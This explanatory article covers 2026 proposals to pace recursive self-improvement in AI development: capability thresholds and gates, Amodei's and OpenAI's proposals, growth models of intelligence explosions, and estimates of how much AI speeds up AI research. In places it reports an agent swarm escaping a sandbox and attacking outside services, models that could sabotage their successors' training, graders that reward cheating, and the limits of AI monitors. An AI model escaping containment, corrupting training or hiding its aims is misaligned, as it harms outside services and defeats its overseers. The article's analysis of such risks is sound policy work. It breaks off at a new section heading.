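# Pacing recursive self-improvement: proposals to make AI developers meet mandatory safety thresholds before they scale further

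## What the proposals ask for and where they came from

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help develop more capable AI systems, which then contribute more to the next ones. During 2026, several frontier developers (the companies that train models at or near the highest capability reached at the time), along with researchers and legislators, proposed rules to keep that process slow enough for people to check its results. The proposals differ a good deal, but many share a mechanism. Someone measures how capable a new model is, or how much AI assistance speeds up the developer's research. If the measurement passes a stated level, called the capability threshold, the developer must show that it meets a standard of safety and security, called the safety bar, before it may take its next step, such as training a stronger model or using the new one to develop its successor.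 The point where the developer must wait is called the gate. An outside auditor or a government agency judges whether the developer has met the safety bar.

### How a frontier model is made, and where a gate could stand

Developers first pretrain a large language model by having a neural network predict each next piece of an enormous body of text. After its errors, the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine what it does. A large run can occupy a data centre for months. The resulting model has learned a great deal but mostly just continues whatever text it receives. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program or carrying out a long job on a computer. A grader scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of behaviour more frequent. This stage produces much of a model's ability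 to act on its own over many steps. It also produces some of the model's bad habits, because training strengthens any behaviour that earns a high score, including cheating.

Evaluators then test the model by giving it questions or staged situations and studying its responses. Some look for dangerous abilities such as hacking, and others for misconduct such as lying. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a cycle in which the developer tests, fixes what it finds and tests again before deciding on release. Meanwhile, the company's own staff may already be using the model, which is called internal deployment. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a policy think tank, estimate that developers use their best models internally for weeks to months before releasing them to the public. These stages can overlap, since a developer can test saved versions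 of a partly trained model and can put one to use before training ends.

AI now helps with much of this work. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has written that developers have for years used models to speed up the arithmetic on their chips and to write code that filters training data (quoted in Eli Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models were writing most of the code at major AI companies by June 2026. Fist and Khan split AI research into software engineering and "research taste", the judgment of which experiments are worth running. They find that AI is improving rapidly at engineering, but that the evidence on research taste is less clear.

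Developers have already voluntarily delayed or slowed work at most of these stages. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) that Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Anthropic also held back the full internal deployment of one frontier model and temporarily stopped releasing new ones. The researcher Ajeya Cotra noted in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed reinforcement learning to work on safety. In each case, the company decided when to pause or slow down and on what conditions to continue.

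A gate's effect depends on when it applies. A gate at release protects the public from the finished model but leaves the company free to use that model to build its successor, which is how recursive self-improvement works. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a related point. Outside testers have often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release, but a misaligned model (one with aims its developers did not intend) could do harm much earlier, for instance by tampering with the training of the next model. A gate before pretraining comes early enough, but evaluators cannot test a model that does not yet exist, so the regulator would have to judge from the previous model and a forecast. A gate before internal deployment falls between the two, when evaluators can examine the model and the company has not yet put it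 to work on research.

### Pacing, pausing and banning

A pause stops development, or all development above some level, for a set time or until a condition is met. A ban makes a class of systems illegal. Pacing lets development continue but limits its speed. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress"; it means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm they have done so.

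That still leaves room for quite different policies. Anton Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes pacing as moving faster while security and public institutions can cope and slower once they cannot. He adds that no one knows how it would work in practice, so opponents attack measures nobody wants and supporters claim benefits that may never arrive. Fist and Khan would restrict only the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks, and would encourage companies to move the staff and computing power into applications of AI and into defences such as better cybersecurity. They argue that innovation as a whole need not slow at all.

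The three policies are also less distinct in practice than in definition. For a developer that cannot meet the safety threshold, pacing amounts to a pause. If no developer can meet it, pacing works as a ban until one can. A threshold scheme can therefore be almost as strict as a ban or hardly strict at all, depending on what the thresholds require. Legislators also combine the policies. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and would pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist (Common Dreams, 2026).

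Amodei opposes a pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has large benefits, and that developers can build it safely. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, use the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China, and resume slowly if the talks fail. Their positions reflect different estimates of how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei believes that even one or two extra years, well spent, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks it will take many years, far more than the United States' lead over China, which would make a slowdown within any one country insufficient. Neither bases his estimate on a settled method for telling when a very capable system is safe.

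### From 1965 to the employees' letter

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and could therefore set off what he called an "intelligence explosion". For decades the argument came with no policy proposal. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The leading developers continued training. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense at the time, because the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, and researchers would have had little to study during the pause. He thinks the difference now is that today's models are worth studying.

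The first voluntary company frameworks, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, appeared the same year. In these, a developer names dangerous capabilities in advance and promises stronger safeguards for any model that reaches them. The threshold and the safety bar in the 2026 proposals come from these documents. The frameworks had no outside judge with the power to refuse, and no penalty for a company that rewrote its own promises.

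Until June 2026, Anthropic had mainly supported laws requiring companies to disclose information. That month Amodei argued that disclosure was no longer enough. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the company's accompanying framework. Qualified third parties would test models for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and a government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The duties would fall only on developers that train models with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps used in training) and that also either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The framework treated automated research as another risk to test for, and a proposal to limit its speed came later.

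The word "pacing" entered the debate through the companies' own staff. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees, from every frontier developer in the United States, signed an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the means to slow down to be available if needed, but the letter commits nobody to using them. This modesty may help explain the letter's wide support. Fist and Khan report that the official accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that the rate of development might need pacing. They also point out that a signatory has to believe that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that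 an option to slow down is a good answer. A reader could agree that full automation would be dangerous but doubt that companies are close to achieving it.

### Amodei's two essays

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. The first was that AI progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Fist and Khan, looking at the same period, considered the evidence on acceleration still unclear. The second was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that act over many steps without supervision) escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody was harmed. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable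 swarm with the same tendencies could take over much of the internet's infrastructure. He did not derive that interval from a measurement.

He proposed three steps. First, companies would take in embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing access like an employee's. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China. The Indian Express explained that these would begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing. At the end of the month, executives of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House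 that included a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

The second essay, which Amodei published on 30 November, turns from what companies might agree to what a law should compel. His reason for the change, as Diario TI reports in *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, is that one company that ignores the rules could endanger everyone, so that compliance should be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicines. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei sets out five principles for such legislation, which would bind frontier developers and leave smaller firms alone:

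1. Risk assessment: a developer would assess the risks each time it begins to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, as well as at release, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Testing and auditing: government agencies, or third parties that they license, would test every frontier model, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.
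3. Embedded evaluators: every frontier developer would have to give independent assessors roughly the access of an employee, so that they could check whether its safeguards are adequate and work as described.
4. A speed limit on RSI: a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones until a waiting period had passed, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days.
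5. Thresholds to meet before further advance: the government could block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability levels "without corresponding improvements in safety and security".

The speed limit imposes a waiting period that ends on a set date unless the agency extends it, whatever the developer has learned in the meantime, whereas a threshold applies until the developer shows that it has met it. That makes thresholds potentially the stronger instrument, but also the one that most needs a reliable test, and Diario TI points out that Amodei gives no values for them and leaves those to a qualified agency. Amodei prefers thresholds to caps on computing power, while Lifland prefers the caps, at least for now. Lifland supports the assessments, the testing and the embedded evaluators, but doubts that regulators can avoid contested judgment calls while the science of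 risk assessment is so immature. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also supports these measures but worries that a company could satisfy such duties only on paper.

OpenAI published its own proposal within hours. *People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI's Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, calls for developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds, which is close to Amodei's fifth principle. It also calls for a moving limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which is not among his five principles. It is more specific about measurement, suggesting perplexity as a common yardstick, which Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes as a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece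 of text. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor the model's behaviour. The proposals differ most on who decides, since OpenAI speaks of standards shared among developers and, as Diario TI observes, assigns the government no specific role.

### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic has a large financial interest in these rules. According to the Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, in *Anthropic* (2026), the company listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026, the month of the second essay, after repeatedly warning investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests. A developer that delays loses sales and perhaps its lead. The Straits Times saw a sign of that pressure in Anthropic's own trial waiting period of 14 days, which is far shorter than the one Amodei recommends for the law. But a law that slowed every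 competitor equally would remove much of the disadvantage of caution. OpenAI openly makes this argument on its own behalf, citing what it lost by pausing in September. Large developers may also gain from rules that they help to write, and Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of seeking this.

None of this settles whether the five principles are sound, but it is a reason to watch what Anthropic supports in Congress. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the legal research group LawAI, called the essay very good but said that Anthropic's record contradicts it. In remarks reprinted by Common Dreams, he said the company has backed only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have overridden certain state AI laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei now writes that federal law should set minimum requirements that states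 can add to, and that advocacy for the five principles will be one of his top priorities. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will continue to oppose strong legislation. He has proposed testing this by writing the federal bill that the essay describes and having the company state publicly whether it supports it.

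## Why AI that builds AI might outrun human control

A speed limit on AI research makes sense only if the research could otherwise go dangerously fast. That depends on whether AI systems that help build their successors could greatly accelerate progress, and whether people would then lose control of the results. These are separate questions, because progress could speed up while people stayed in charge, and a developer can lose control of its systems at the present pace, as OpenAI did with its agents in July.

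### A simple model of the feedback loop

I. J. Good thought the machine he described would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop of AI improving AI can run through many AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and data centres, so Good's argument does not require one program to rewrite its own code. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes three such loops. The classic one is in software, where AI improves the algorithms, data and training methods that produce the next AI.

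Economists model this loop with a single equation. Let A stand for the level of AI software, which they usually measure as efficiency: the less computing power a developer needs to train a model of a given ability, the higher A is. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a sense of the scale. The computing needed to match GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had fallen by a factor of about 700 by 2026. The equation is

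dA/dt = k·A^(1+e)

The left side is the rate at which software improves, and k is a constant that sets the initial pace. The number e reflects two opposing effects. Better software gives a developer more AI labour from the same chips, which speeds up research. But researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more work. Growth accelerates if the first effect is stronger, which makes e positive, and slows if the second is stronger, which makes e negative.

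The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* how this equation follows from a standard theory of economic growth with two parameters. The first, λ, measures how much extra progress extra researchers bring, and is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. The second, β, measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, AI labour rises in proportion to A, and e equals λ − β.

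Under the equation, each doubling of A takes 2^(−e) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes 6 months. With e = 0.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, so the second takes 5.2 months and the third about 4.5. Infinitely many doublings would then take a total of 6/(1 − 0.87), or about 46 months. With e = −0.2, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last, so software keeps improving forever but more and more slowly.

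| | e = 0.2 | e = 0 | e = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Fifth doubling | 3.4 months | 6 months | 10.4 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 6 months | 20.9 months |
| All ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | 35 months | 60 months | 121 months |

A modest change in e can therefore determine whether a thousandfold gain takes three years or ten. Evidence that research is getting harder does not show whether e is positive or negative. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that in many industries each improvement now takes more research effort than it used to, but progress can still accelerate if the amount of research grows faster than its difficulty.

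Software will not actually become infinitely good after 46 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes a real process would reach infinity, because software presumably has some best possible level, and growth would flatten out as software approached it. Each trip round the loop also takes time, because someone, or some system, has to design a change, train a model with it and put that model to work. In the example with e = 0.2, the thirtieth doubling would take about three days, but pretraining a frontier model can take months.

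Ord proves that A can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time, his term for the length of each trip, shrinks towards zero fast enough. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined such a case in 1985, in which AI did the work of making computers faster and each doubling of their speed halved the time needed for the next. If the first doubling took two years, the second would take one year and the third six months, and computer speed would become infinite after four years. The real series would break off early because chip factories cannot be rebuilt that quickly.

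This removes the infinity but leaves most of the concern. Even if each generation takes a fixed time, such as three months, growth can be faster than exponential if each generation improves by a larger factor than the one before. Ord considers this the normal outcome when such a loop is strong. The improvement would also arrive in large jumps, with few intermediate systems to study.

### Experiments and computing power

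The equation assumes that research needs only thinking, but researchers also need chips to run experiments, such as training small models to see whether an idea works. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. A company with a million AI researchers would have far more ideas to test with the same number of chips.

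How much AI can speed up research depends on whether thinking and computing are substitutes or complements. They are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, as when better researchers choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from each. They are complements if neither is much use without the other, as with drivers and lorries. Suppose a project takes five days of thinking followed by five days of experiments. If AI makes the thinking instantaneous but the same experiments are still needed, the project takes five days, however intelligent the AI is. If the AI also chooses experiments so well that half become unnecessary, the project takes two and a half days.

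In the growth equation, λ = 1 and β = 0.8 give e = 0.2, which means explosive growth. But if labour makes up only half of research effort, and a fixed amount of experimental computing makes up the other half, doubling the AI labour raises research effort by only about 40%. Then e becomes 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, and growth slows even though AI still does all the labour. This example treats labour and computing as an intermediate case between substitutes and complements. If they are strong complements, extra labour adds less and less as it becomes abundant, so growth could start explosively and then stall.

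Nobody has measured well which case applies. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who also co-wrote Cunningham's paper, tried to estimate it in earlier work from variation in the relative prices of labour and computing, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers could run experiments that give research teams randomly assigned amounts of labour and computing. A cheaper method would be to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

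The brake might be weak. More efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments, and if the computing power needed for every experiment fell in proportion as A rose, the brake would disappear from the equation. Companies can also use the revenue from better models to buy more chips, and the world's total AI computing capacity has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. But Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many improvements in algorithms help mainly at large scale. Researchers would then have to test them in large runs, and a company with fixed computing power could not take full advantage of them.

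Software has its own bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a model run faster on a chip, and least where it takes many, such as designing a new kind of model. If AI improves only some of the steps in training, the remaining steps come to use most of the resources, and the acceleration ends as a "growth spurt". Some of the improved steps also have limited room for improvement, since a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. And AI might become much better at the narrow tasks that AI research rewards without a similar gain in broader abilities. That would reduce the effect on the economy, but not necessarily the danger, because programming results also take few resources to check, and skill at programming carries over to hacking.

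### What the estimates support

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which summarizes work by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, concludes from historical data that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns and significantly accelerate progress. This conclusion applies only if AI systems can handle the whole cycle of AI research, from choosing the question to refining the new system.

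A paper that 22 researchers published on 28 September 2026 develops the same argument. The researchers include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, says in a summary titled *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* that only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research. Full automation could add the equivalent of millions more, because companies can copy AI systems and run them in parallel. That workforce would grow as the systems helped to build better ones.

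The paper's figures depend on the return to research, r, which in the growth theory above is λ divided by β. If r is greater than 1, e is positive and progress accelerates. The Chinese journalist 董, in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, reports that the paper's central estimates of r, about 1.2 to 1.9, come from historical data on three areas of AI research. If AI research became fully automated and similar returns continued, the pace of progress could rise tenfold in about a year and a half. A year's progress at today's rate would then take about five weeks.

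That result depends heavily on where r falls in the range. With λ = 1 and a first doubling of six months, the simple equation gives a tenfold pace after about 19 months if r is 1.9, when software is about 130 times as efficient. If r is 1.2, reaching the same pace takes about four years and a millionfold gain in efficiency. Software efficiency has improved more than 130-fold since GPT-2, but no one knows whether a further millionfold gain is possible. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) lists the researchers' reasons for regarding an explosion as uncertain: limits on hardware, the difficulty of automating everything, and diminishing returns could each slow the process or prevent it.

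Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain acceleration by itself, without growth in staff or computing. They multiply three numbers, and the product must exceed 1:

- The return to research, which they put at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have each grown about threefold a year.
- The rise in capability that comes from more efficient software. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI models, and estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
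- The extra research effort that each additional point brings, for which they have almost no direct evidence.

They therefore work backwards and find that each point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They compare this with a survey in which Anthropic staff estimated a fourfold gain in their own productivity. Spread over the 16 points that Claude models had gained since February 2025, that gain is about 9% a point, and the true figure may be lower because the survey probably exaggerates. They conclude that self-sustaining acceleration has not begun, though the feedback appears to be strengthening.

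This does not contradict the 22 authors, because they consider what would happen after full automation, while Cunningham and colleagues measure a period when people still did much of the work. Their estimates of the return to research do differ, which matters because a return of exactly 1 would put a fully automated developer on the boundary between slowing down and accelerating, even before allowing for the limit on experiments. Cunningham's result also depends on the figure for past software progress. Replacing threefold a year with another of the paper's estimates, tenfold, would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, below the survey's 9%. In notes for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, two of the paper's authors call the calibration a loose first draft and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

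METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) surveyed eight experts in AI research or forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events. The experts gave a median probability of 20% that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, and the superforecasters gave 8%. When told to assume that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters raised their estimate to 18%, while the experts' barely moved. Both groups were tiny and answered before most of the evidence from 2026 existed. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than those at frontier developers. The developers' staff see more of the unpublished evidence, but they also work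 for companies whose value depends on rapid progress.

### From speed to loss of control

Faster progress would be less worrying if safety work sped up equally, but Ord expects that AI capabilities would outpace safety research, careful decision-making inside companies and society's ability to respond.

One reason is that some testing takes a fixed amount of time. A study of how people fare after using a model for three months lasts three months, however quickly the developer built the model. Suppose a full set of tests takes two months. In the example with e = 0.2, the tests at first fit easily into the six months that software takes to double. By the ninth doubling, less than three years later, the software doubles before the tests finish. The developer must then either wait or let a model it has not fully tested do the research for the next one. Fist and Khan cannot rule out that jumps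 as large as Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking skills alarmed governments, will come every week or even every day.

AI can do some of the testing and safety research too. Fist and Khan describe an experiment on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. The result is encouraging, but the problem had a score that showed whether a method worked. If AI helps most where results are easy to check, as Cunningham and colleagues expect, it may help least with questions such as whether a model is hiding its aims, where a wrong but reassuring answer can look correct. Safety work could then go much faster overall but still be limited by its slowest part.

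A second danger is that flaws could pass from one model to the next. A model influences what another learns when it writes the other's training data, grades its answers or designs its tasks. If the grader wrongly rewards a kind of cheating, the model it grades will learn to cheat that way, and may later grade others by the same mistaken standard. Ord adds that a single misaligned system could deliberately corrupt every model after it.

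More generations also mean more chances for a flaw to enter. If, for illustration, each new model had a 2% chance of acquiring a serious flaw that tests missed and later models inherited, the chance of at least one such flaw after 20 generations would be about 33%. Each generation also gives people another chance to find and repair old flaws, but only if they have time to look and can understand what they find.

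That understanding may be the hardest thing to keep. If a few thousand people supervised the equivalent of several million researchers, each person would be responsible for about a thousand. They could read only a small sample of the work and would have to rely on other AI systems to check the rest. Dawn Song, one of the 22 authors and a vice president for AI research at Meta, told the Wall Street Journal that monitoring AI agents now requires AI because people cannot do it by themselves (reported in 정, 2026, *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*). An AI monitor may work well, but someone has to verify that it does, and a monitor built from the same kind of model as the system it checks may share the flaws it is supposed to catch.

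Some of the people closest to the work have become more worried. Pachocki wrote in September that AI's rapid evolution was making it harder for people to understand and control, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, said the same month that he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Both statements are judgments, but Christiano's carries some weight because he had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually.

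The 22 authors describe two further risks of an explosion. Society might have too little time to prepare for AI-assisted pandemics, cyberattacks or mass unemployment. A small lead in AI could also become decisive, giving one company or state power that no court, parliament or rival could check. Even a perfectly obedient AI would give its owner this advantage. The authors ask governments to require embedded auditors and reports on the automation of research. They also ask governments to develop ways to constrain that automation, including safety requirements for further development and a limit on how fast capabilities grow.

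### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy and works at OpenAI, objects that this debate confuses two kinds of recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself. Blacksmiths used iron tools to make better iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and develops its successor by itself, which is close to what others call full RSI. Ball says strong recursion has never happened, and that handing control of AI development to AI would be a bad idea that laws should prevent. But he sees no reason to ban weak recursion, which has driven technological progress for centuries and which AI companies need for their safety work.

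Ball's employer would gain from a rule that left weak recursion alone, though he says he speaks only for himself. His distinction is useful because the word "automation" can cover both faster research and research without people. When METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, Ball asked who had specified the tasks. If people had, the finding was evidence only of faster research. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the same distinction, arguing that useful research assistance does not demonstrate a sustained and highly autonomous process of improvement.

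But the distinction answers only part of the argument. The growth equation doesn't include who is in charge, so progress could accelerate sharply while people still chose every goal. Ball accepts that weak recursion could soon make AI advance faster than ever before and increase the risk of large-scale harm. Fixed testing times would be a problem in that case too. Strong recursion is most relevant to inherited flaws and the loss of human understanding, and it could cause both even if diminishing returns kept progress slow.

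Critics of Ball's position can also reply that weak recursion may become strong recursion without anyone deciding that it should. Fist and Khan observe that each recent model has taken over more research tasks from people. Ball himself wrote in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, from February 2026, that OpenAI staff had used early versions of a model to find faults in its own training run, and that he expected such automation to expand considerably within a year. A company might next let AI choose among experiments, then propose research goals, with a manager approving its proposals. If the manager no longer has the time or knowledge to refuse, the company is close to strong recursion, even though a person is still formally in charge. Competition encourages each step, since a company that waits for human approval moves more slowly than one that does not.

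The transition is not inevitable. The tasks that remain with people may be the hardest for AI, and companies have their own reasons to keep control of what they build. Ball's preferred safeguards, which include embedded evaluators, audits and the disclosure of incidents, could also reveal the transition as it happens, but evaluators would need to know more than how much of the code AI writes. The 22 authors want companies to report whether and how they use AI in high-stakes research decisions, which comes closer to showing whether people still direct the work.

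## How much AI is speeding up AI research

The research speed-up is the factor by which AI assistance raises the pace of AI progress. A limit on recursive self-improvement that depends on speed needs some way to measure this factor. Nobody can measure it directly, because there is no identical developer doing the same research without AI to compare against. Researchers instead estimate it from things they can count or ask about, such as lines of code, hours of work and test scores.

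*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI lets engineers work 1.6 times as fast but makes AI progress as a whole only 1.15 or 1.2 times as fast. The effect on overall progress is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour that research needs, and better algorithms require computing power for experiments as well as labour. Better algorithms also account for perhaps 60 to 80% of AI progress, while larger training runs and more data supply the rest.

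### Counting code

Companies often report how much of their code AI writes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) gives a figure of 50% of new code at Google. This share is easy to track but is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research. It cannot exceed 100%, even if models keep improving, and a programmer who spends the saved time checking the AI's code gains little.

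The amount of code is more informative. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged (added to the company's shared code) eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what this would mean for research if each line were as useful as before. He used a standard economic formula:

Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Y is a researcher's total output, C is the amount of code, and N is everything else, such as thinking and writing. β is the share of working time that coding took before AI. If β is 0.5 and C rises eightfold while N stays the same, total output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

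This formula assumes that code and other work are partway between substitutes and complements, but the result barely depends on that choice. If they are strong complements, researchers would shift their time to other work, and AI would have had to make coding about 23 times as fast for their code to grow eightfold. That would free so much time that their total output would still rise 2.75-fold. If they are close substitutes, researchers would spend nearly all their time coding, so AI would have had to make coding only about four times as fast to produce the same growth in code, and total output would rise 3.07-fold.

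A line of code may be worth less than it used to be. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If AI's code is 1.83 times as long as a person's for the same function, the real increase is about 4.4-fold, and Kwa's estimate falls to about 2 once he also allows for AI helping less with important code. People also use AI to produce code they wouldn't have written by hand, sometimes for fun. But Kwa assumed that AI helps only with coding, so his figure is too low if it helps with other work. His central estimate is about 2.5, though some of his colleagues disagree with it.

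Kwa accounts for the limit on computing power with a rough formula from the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to L^0.55 × K^0.45, where L is labour and K is computing power. If computing power is fixed and researchers produce 2.83 times as much, the pace rises to only 1.77 times its previous level. Doubling the pace would take 3.5 times the output. Anthropic's statement in April that AI was "well short" of doubling its overall pace is therefore consistent with Kwa's calculation that its researchers had more than doubled their output.

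The formula also shows that any threshold that counts only AI's contribution would miss speedups from other sources. In one of Kwa's examples, a developer's computing power grows eightfold in two years while its researchers become 3.5 times as productive. Its research then goes 5.1 times as fast, but AI assistance accounts for only a factor of two.

### Asking the people who do the work

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about their use of AI. It asked separately about the speed and value of their work, because AI makes some unimportant tasks so quick that people start doing them. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that the project barely needs. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question.

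Even the answers about value may be too high. METR's employees, who know from its earlier research that people overrate their gains from AI, gave the lowest estimates. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by only two of them, and judged that both had exaggerated. The sample may also be unrepresentative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

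Surveys inside Anthropic have similar problems. In March, its staff reported a median fourfold gain in productivity. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, explains that if taken literally, this would make AI as useful to the company as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including thinking and meetings. Redwood considered this very unlikely. Earlier surveys at Anthropic, for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, had fewer than 20 respondents each. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and criticised the sample size, the wording and the coarse answer options. It also found that the company had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers about their colleagues, since they may give less biased answers than the people doing the work.

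### Controlled trials

A randomised trial can measure how AI affects developers' speed without relying on their impressions. In METR's first such trial, in early 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had saved them about 20% of their time.

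METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks now took the original developers 18% less time (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both results are compatible with no effect.

METR considers even these results unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50% of participants said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers who did other work while an AI agent was running found it hard to record their hours. The trial probably missed the people and tasks that gained most from AI, so METR thinks the true gain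 was likely larger than the one it measured.

The same problem will get worse as AI improves, since the people whose work AI speeds up most will be the least willing to work without it. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. These might measure the time saved more accurately, but they still wouldn't show how much faster AI lets a company improve its models.

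### The share of research that AI leads

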